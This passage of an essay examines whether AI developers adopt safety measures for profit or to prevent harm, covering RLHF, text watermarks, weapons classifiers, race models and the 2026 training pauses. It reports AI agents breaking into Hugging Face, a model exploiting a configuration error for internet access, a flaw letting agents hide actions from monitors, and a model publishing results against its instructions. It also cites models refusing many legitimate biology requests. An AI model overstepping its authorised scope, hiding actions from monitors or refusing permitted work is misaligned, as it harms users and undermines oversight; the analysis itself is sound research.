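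Another commenter suggested that RLHF might be only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning at producing good answers, but much better at avoiding bad ones. A company's decision to release a product might then depend largely on how well it could prevent unwanted behaviour. The commenter called this a fairly uninformed guess, and the idea doesn't fit InstructGPT, whose comparison stages barely reduced toxicity. But OpenAI's toxicity tests did not include users trying hard to provoke the model.

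Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, explained why ordinary tests could miss the commercial value of avoiding bad output. Benchmarks usually measure average performance on a fixed set of ordinary tasks. A large company also has to worry about the worst answers hostile users can obtain, and a small difference in accuracy is a poor guide to those. He added that Bing's chatbot could search the web, so users could plant text online for it to find, and the benchmarks didn't test for this.

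An example with invented figures shows how much the financial value of helpfulness gains and harm reduction can differ. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a year and earns a tenth of a cent from each good one. Raising the share of good answers from 80% to 82% earns another $20,000. If the same training also prevents ten scandals, each caused by one answer and costing $1 million, it saves $10 million. Those ten answers would be one in every 100 million, so a benchmark with a few thousand questions would almost certainly miss them.

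Habryka thought the Bing chatbot, which had insulted users, supported his case. He relied on a guess by Branwen, who suspected that Microsoft had licensed a model from OpenAI that hadn't been trained with RLHF and rushed it out to beat Google. If so, Habryka argued, a chatbot needed RLHF, not just supervised training, to make money.

That went beyond the evidence, since the guess was unconfirmed and Microsoft kept the chatbot running. A third commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. The chatbot repeated itself a lot, while davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Habryka found this plausible but predicted that the chatbot would still fail far more seriously than ChatGPT if Microsoft relied only on more supervised training.

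The general argument doesn't depend on how Microsoft trained its chatbot. *The RLHF battle lines are drawn*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicted that the most popular models would face more pressure from society and the media to be safe once they reached consumers. A company under that pressure can want fewer abusive answers for the same reason it wants fewer crashes.

### A technique that pays for itself

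*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) uses RLHF as its main example of a safety method that also makes models more capable. It argues that the leading AI companies probably adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete, not out of heartfelt concern about human extinction. It presents this as encouraging, because even companies that cared little about safety would have to use other safety methods if those also improved performance.

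In a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than those colleagues were. The survey shows that many safety researchers were open to methods that improve both capabilities and alignment, but not that such methods are common.

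One reader questioned whether RLHF had a negative tax. The reader argued that a model would probably seem more capable to users if its developer told raters to reward only helpful answers and ignore harm. Refusals were already a common complaint. RLHF might then take little extra work to develop, because raters judge helpfulness and ethics together, while the part that makes a model refuse still makes it somewhat less useful each time someone uses it.

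In reply, the writers distinguished methods that can improve either safety or capability from methods that inherently improve both, and put RLHF in the second group. They said GPT-4 differed from its base model in far more than whether it would use rude words.

In Anthropic's experiments, crowdworkers found models trained only for helpfulness more helpful than those also trained for harmlessness. Training for both still made models much more useful than their base models, which is enough to explain why companies adopted it. But this doesn't show that the harmlessness training itself made them more useful.

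### Whether preference training hides failures

One critic raised a more basic objection, that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse by hiding failures. RLHF teaches models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad. If researchers then judge a model by how often it takes such actions, it will look safe even if it would cause harm that nobody noticed. The critic added that RLHF makes AI more valuable, which encourages companies to build more of it. If companies favoured a method like that, its true alignment tax would be large and positive.

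*The case for a negative alignment tax* agrees that RLHF is far from perfect and will probably not work for much more advanced systems, but argues that current models would not be safer without it. Without any such technique, it says, leading models might explain how to make anthrax or bombs to anyone who asked. In its view, preventing this kind of misuse matters even if RLHF leaves the larger problem unsolved.

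This answers the claim that RLHF does nothing useful, but not the claim that it makes researchers overconfident. The example also depends on refusal training, which InstructGPT's RLHF did not include.

Christiano had given a better answer in 2023 to the worry about hidden failures. He wrote that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study them. They can also deliberately train a model on the judgments of a weak or easily misled supervisor, then have a stronger one check the results. He doubted that leaving the obvious problems in place would force anyone to find deeper solutions, since developers would try other quick fixes first. His argument is persuasive about what researchers can do, but a company that has got rid of the failures its customers complain about may have little commercial reason to pay for such studies.

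If the critic is right, companies could have adopted RLHF to reduce harm and still have reduced only the harm that people can see. That would mostly be enough for a company protecting its reputation, because a failure that nobody recognises causes no scandal. But a company trying to prevent harm for its own sake would have reason to keep looking for failures after users had stopped complaining.

### Who was trying to persuade whom

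A company's safety researchers had reason to stress usefulness to their colleagues, because a product team is more likely to accept a method that customers like. Sutskever's claim that aligned models did better in the market would have helped their case. The company also had reason to stress safety to the public, particularly after complaints about GPT-3's toxic output. The same person could honestly emphasise different benefits to each audience, so emphasis alone is weak evidence of motive.

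People in the later disputes also had incentives. Christiano was answering the charge that his work had hastened dangerous AI, which gave him a motive to think the work's commercial effect was small. Habryka had argued for years that RLHF removed commercial obstacles, so ChatGPT's success was a chance to show that he had been right. *The case for a negative alignment tax* encouraged researchers and start-ups to look for methods with both benefits, and RLHF was its best precedent. These incentives don't make the claims wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to measurements and to admissions that didn't suit the speaker, such as OpenAI's statement that toxicity fell only slightly and Christiano's concession that supervised fine-tuning was worse.

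Even people who knew Schulman personally disagreed about his motives. Habryka thought Schulman cared enough about safety that he might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him it mainly helped companies sell AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Customers sent half of the API's traffic to InstructGPT before it became the default. They could choose it without sharing Christiano's reason for developing RLHF, or even knowing about it.

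## Safety methods that bring no matching product benefit

Customers had a reason to choose InstructGPT because it answered them better. Marking text as machine-written or refusing to help build weapons doesn't improve a chatbot's answers for ordinary customers, so methods like these are a better test than preference training of how much developers will do solely to reduce harm.

### A rule for adoption

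The earlier rule, U + H > T, counted only what a reduction in harm was worth to the developer. A fuller version starts from what it is worth to everyone. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure all of its terms. A developer adopts a method if

R + s · H > C

R is the gain to the product, which is negative if users like the product less. H is the value to everyone of the harm avoided. The developer would bear only a share, s, of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. C is the cost of building and running the method.

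Suppose a safeguard annoys some users (R = −5), prevents a lot of harm (H = 200) and costs C = 10. The developer adopts it only if 200s is more than 15, which means that s, the developer's share of the benefit from preventing harm, must be above 7.5%. At 5%, the developer would leave the safeguard out, although adopting it would make everyone together better off by 185. The developer would adopt a method with R = 100 and the same cost even if it prevented no harm. Helpfulness training was close to that case, with a large R and a small C.

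A law that makes developers pay for damage can raise s, as can an incident that makes the public watch more closely. A developer whose leaders care about harm to strangers will also act as if s were higher than its legal liability suggests. A costly safeguard is therefore evidence that s is high, but it doesn't show which of these reasons led the developer to adopt it.

### How rivals change the calculation

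R also depends on what competitors do, because annoyed users can only leave if there is another product they can use. Economists and computer scientists have studied this with models of a race between AI developers, in which safety slows developers down.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an early model, published by Armstrong and others in 2016. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Less safety improves its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely, and each firm's cuts encourage its competitors to cut too. The result depends partly on enmity, e, which measures how much a firm minds a rival winning. With n evenly matched firms, each can expect

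payoff = (chance of no disaster) · [ 1/n + (1 − e) · (n − 1)/n ]

With two firms, the bracket equals ½ if each sees a rival's win as worthless (e = 1) and 1 if neither minds losing (e = 0), so avoiding a disaster is worth twice as much to each firm in the second case.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) uses a race with repeated rounds. Two firms share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. A safe firm pays c for precautions, and an unsafe one moves v times as fast. In each round a firm earns:

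| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | b/2 − c | b/(v + 1) − c |
| Firm is unsafe | v·b/(v + 1) | b/2 |

If b = 100, c = 10 and v = 1.5, a firm with a safe rival earns 40 by being safe and 60 by being unsafe. With an unsafe rival, it earns 30 by being safe and 50 by being unsafe. Skipping precautions therefore earns the firm 20 more in either case, before accounting for the risk of disaster.

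*Both eyes open* (2023), which builds on the same kind of race, finds that firms choose safety if the risk is high enough. At intermediate risks, the race can settle with all firms careful or all careless, so a firm's choice may depend on what it expects the others to do. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance, p, that the public finds out about an unsafe firm and stops buying its products. With the figures above, an unsafe firm facing a safe rival would then earn 60 · (1 − p), which is less than 40 when p is above one third. In the adoption rule, s includes this risk of exposure.

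Outside intervention doesn't always make such races safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak rules can reduce safety in a model where a general developer shares revenue with the specialists who adapt its technology. These theoretical results show how incentives can work, but not how strong they are at a real company.

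### Benefits that nobody sees

Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas and products spread, offers another reason to expect slow adoption of these methods. According to EBSCO's summary of his work, people adopt an innovation faster if it looks better than what they had, fits their needs, is simple, and is easy to try and to observe. Preference training did well on all of these. OpenAI's customers could send the same prompt to the old and new models and see the difference within seconds.

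Rogers separately discussed preventive innovations, such as seat belts, which people adopt now to make something bad less likely later. These innovations spread slowly because their benefit is delayed and uncertain, and because nothing visible happens when they work. A driver who never crashes learns nothing about the belt's value. Likewise, a developer that blocks a request about poisons rarely finds out whether the person was dangerous.

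Much of Rogers's evidence came from individuals, such as farmers deciding what to plant. Companies may plan further ahead, and they do pay for fire alarms and computer security. But a law, an insurer or a large customer often requires those protections, and AI developers have had few such requirements.

### A watermark for ChatGPT's text

OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT that would have helped teachers recognise machine-written essays. It slightly changes how the model chooses words, which leaves a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024), which drew on documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and could supposedly be released right away.

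In an April 2023 OpenAI survey, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

These answers fit the rule closely. The general public would get most of the benefit, and ChatGPT's users would bear the inconvenience. The condition about a rival also matters, because users would have less reason to leave ChatGPT if every chatbot had a watermark. If that raised R in the earlier example from −5 to zero, the share of harm needed for adoption would fall from 7.5% to 5%. Willison thought a watermark might make sense if ChatGPT were the only product of its kind, but that with several good ones available it was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage.

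OpenAI also had a reason to drop the ChatGPT watermark that had nothing to do with sales. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*, internal documents called the watermark 99.9% effective, but OpenAI said that people could easily defeat it by having another AI model reword the text. The survey also recorded what users said they would do, which may exaggerate what they would have done. So the threat to ChatGPT's popularity probably influenced the decision, but the evidence doesn't show that it was decisive.

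Unlike OpenAI, Google added a text watermark, called SynthID, to its chatbot Gemini in 2024. In Google's live test of nearly 20 million answers, reported in *Nature* that October, users rated the watermarked answers about as highly as the others. But the test measured whether the watermark made the writing worse, while OpenAI's users were worried about being caught. Google did not announce a detector for outsiders until 2025, so a student using Gemini had little to fear from the watermark at first, and R was probably close to zero.

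OpenAI has been more willing to label images than text. The Decoder notes that the company attaches a record of origin to pictures from its DALL-E 3 generator and tracks later edits. Few people hand in generated pictures as homework, so OpenAI loses little goodwill by labeling them. For text, the law may matter more than any company's preference. The European Union's AI Act requires machine-generated text to be marked in a form that software can detect, and this requirement would also apply to OpenAI's competitors.

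### Filters against weapons misuse

Anthropic has paid for a safeguard that few customers would ask for. Its "constitutional classifiers" are additional models that check requests and answers and block any that could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic switched them on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. No law required this, but its own Responsible Scaling Policy called for stronger protection once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would give real help to someone with basic technical training.

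*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Although that average increase was small, the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of questions from a broad chemistry exam. Anthropic could reduce these mistakes at the same level of protection only by using larger classifiers, which cost more to run.

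A new design, which Anthropic described in January 2026, reduced both the added computation and the refusals of harmless traffic. A detector that uses very little computation monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic reported that this system added about 1% to computation and refused about 0.05% of harmless traffic.

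The 2025 decision is therefore more revealing. Even slight concern about weapons would be enough to justify a cost of 1%, but a cost of nearly 24% required a stronger reason, though not necessarily concern for the public. A poisoning traced to Claude could ruin Anthropic, so s is larger for this harm than for cheating at school.

Specialists can still lose a lot. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether recent Claude models would screen biological sequences for hazards, and counted how often they declined to engage at all:

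| Model | Declined for toxins | Declined for harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

The test doesn't distinguish the classifiers' refusals from the models' own. Either way, a biologist using Sonnet 5 for this work would have had more than a third of their legitimate requests refused. Many of those refusals were avoidable, since Opus 4.8 declined nearly as many toxin requests while wrongly refusing far fewer legitimate ones.

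### A pledge to pause, and its removal

In the same policy, Anthropic had made a more demanding promise to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

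The race models predict this sort of condition. A company loses little by pausing when it is far ahead, but a great deal when a rival is close behind. The change also has a safety argument, since a careful developer that stops alone may leave less careful ones to set the pace. But leading developers are usually close together, so a promise to pause only with a large lead would seldom apply.

Anthropic kept its classifiers but dropped its pledge to pause. The classifiers had a known downside that its engineers could reduce, but nobody could predict how long a pause would last or how many customers would leave during it.

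### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its training twice within a few months. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, gives the break-in as one reason for stopping training. The other was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

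OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also isolated its research systems more strictly, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The new safeguards included a monitoring system in which small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. That is close to the extra computing Anthropic's first classifiers needed, but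 much of OpenAI's monitoring covers training and internal tests, which customers don't see.

*OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, an online discussion of the announcement, includes a complaint that OpenAI stopped only some of its training, and for only two weeks. One participant mentioned the company's finances, which hints that a pause may also have saved money.

The next stoppage was broader. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found flaws it hadn't known about.

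An expensive safeguard can prevent less harm than its developer believes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses during a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

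Anthropic's delay did not follow a comparable event. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the stage that produces a base model, from November until at least January because it first wanted better security for the model and better alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. He called six weeks very substantial given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half of its lead.

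UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the lost time. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

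### What moved the companies

Incidents are the clearest cause of OpenAI's pauses. An attack by the company's own agents had been only a possibility in a policy document until July, when one harmed a victim and was publicly linked to OpenAI. This raised both H and s in the adoption rule. OpenAI's safety framework also mattered in August, because the company applied its strictest controls to Astra once it decided the model might be at the Critical level.

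Law had little direct part in this. In August, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that there was no formal agreement to slow down. However, he pointed to a White House plan to vet leading models before release and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry body to test them. Companies that expect rules may act early to try to shape them.

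Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by self-interest. No incident preceded it and no law required it. Anthropic's revised policy had also made pausing conditional on a lead that Amodei's description suggests companies seldom have. Concern about harm is a natural explanation. Staff may also have pressed for the delay. The researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly left Anthropic in September, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives, but there is no direct evidence that his departure, or anyone else's, influenced the decision.

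The delay may also have harmed developers less than it appears. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor cited by UA.News, argued that slowing down suits them. Each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so investors can see a path to profit more easily if spending slows. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and its share price rose by 16% on the day of the announcement. The rise suggests that investors weren't alarmed, but it is weak evidence because the company also joined a major stock index and received a favourable analyst's report that day.

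These decisions refute the strongest version of the product-benefit argument, that developers never make a real sacrifice for safety alone. But the sacrifices were limited, since OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks and both companies meant to carry on. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business report, says OpenAI later described the pause as a real competitive disadvantage. The report gives no figure, and OpenAI has a reason to stress what it gave up because it is asking for rules that would bind its rivals.

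### Asking for rules that bind everyone

Both companies have argued that voluntary restraint is not enough. When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. Amodei said in his November essay that only a law could ensure that every company complied.

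According to UA.News, he proposed that the United States require companies to assess risks before each new training run and each release. Government bodies or licensed auditors would test the models and could block dangerous ones, and independent experts would work inside the companies. He also wanted limits on how fast AI systems could improve their successors. At first, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to build the next one, with some exceptions for safety work.

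OpenAI replied within hours. It proposed a ceiling on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, which would rise as companies proved that their safeguards worked at each level. It did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

In the race models, such a rule lets each company expect more care from its rivals, so a careful developer loses fewer customers to careless ones. A private agreement could have the same effect, but competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law, and OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether this would be legal.

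Rules can also protect the companies that ask for them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Amodei said the rules he proposed should apply only to the most powerful models and those close to them, but left regulators to set the threshold. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. He has a commercial interest too, because Nvidia sells the equipment for training new models.

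### What companies choose to research

Pauses and product launches are rare events, and companies' research shows their priorities over a longer period. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The three researchers, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put each paper in the category that fitted it best:

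| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback, including RLHF | 31 |
| Working out what happens inside a model (interpretability) | 19 |
| Reliability on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately flawed models for study | 1 |
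| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be working against their developer | 0 |

The researchers then considered whether each research topic would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback did well on all three, and they judged that its largest benefit was more helpful models. They expected companies to keep working on methods that were nearly ready to use, such as RLHF, and to do less on speculative ones.

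Research was expected to grow little in three areas: deliberately flawed models, interactions between AI systems, and safe designs. A company that builds a deceptive model to study deception may alarm the public, and the results could be used against it in court. When several companies' systems cause damage together, it may be unclear whom to blame, which leaves each company with a small share of the blame.

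The counts agree with the adoption rule, with the notable exception of interpretability, which came second although its benefit to products was indirect. Interpretability tools have seen little use in production, as have methods for making safeguards hard to remove from a model. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do.

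Paper counts can miss the most valuable or sensitive work at companies, which they may keep secret. The researchers also judged the incentives by reasoning rather than by measuring them, and they left out the values of staff and leaders. Still, their prediction that work on controlling untrustworthy models would increase if outsiders showed it was promising has held up well. OpenAI's monitoring system of August 2026 does much of what control research proposed, two years after the count found no papers on the topic. An attack by OpenAI's own agents had made the need for control much harder to ignore.

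### Safety scores that rise with ability

Some safety problems may shrink just because models get better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which. They gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then ranked the models by ability and by their score on each safety test, where higher is always better, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

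| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is morally wrong | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Answers that score well for human preference (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Users' votes (Chatbot Arena) | 62% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −31% |
| Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
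| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests mostly rose with general ability. A developer trying only to build a stronger model would tend to improve these scores anyway, and could advertise the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing. More capable models also flattered users more and knew more about weapons, so reducing either problem takes deliberate work.

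The human preference scores are the most relevant to RLHF. Ren and colleagues conclude that tests of "alignment" with human preferences largely measure ability, so a company can raise its scores on them without making its models safer. The correlation supports the view that preference training also serves commercial aims, but it doesn't show that the training adds nothing of its own. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment and Hugging Face's work on Zephyr, which each held the base model fixed, further training produced large gains.

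General ability is also an imperfect measure of product benefit. Resistance to hostile prompts didn't rise with ability, but a bank might pay for it. Users may enjoy some flattery, which would give a developer even less reason to remove it than the correlation suggests. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and later training methods may have changed some of these patterns.

### When staying within instructions is part of the product

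Safety and usefulness may be starting to overlap more as companies sell agents instead of chatbots. A mistake about its limits leads a chatbot to write a bad answer, but it can lead an agent with access to a customer's files and accounts to delete records, spend money or publish something private.

OpenAI reported that in its own tests, earlier models stopped and reported back when they ran into the limits of their restricted environment, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept looking for a way around them. During one exercise, the newer model found a real improvement in how to train a small language model, then posted the result publicly against its instructions. A customer would have wanted the model to find the improvement without publishing it.

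Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is a safety failure that business customers would also notice as a product defect. OpenAI gave up or delayed the income from a new model, but releasing it could have cost more. For this kind of safety, R may be well above zero.

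The benefit has two limits. Customers reward an agent for respecting their own instructions, which does nothing to stop a customer who wants to cause harm. They also notice only the violations that affect them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed another company, and an agent that quietly exceeded its authority while finishing the job might look like a good product. Persistence makes this worse because it leads an agent to test its limits but also helps it complete difficult work. A developer selling agents has a commercial reason to prevent the oversteps that customers can see, but it would need some other reason to pay for finding the rest.
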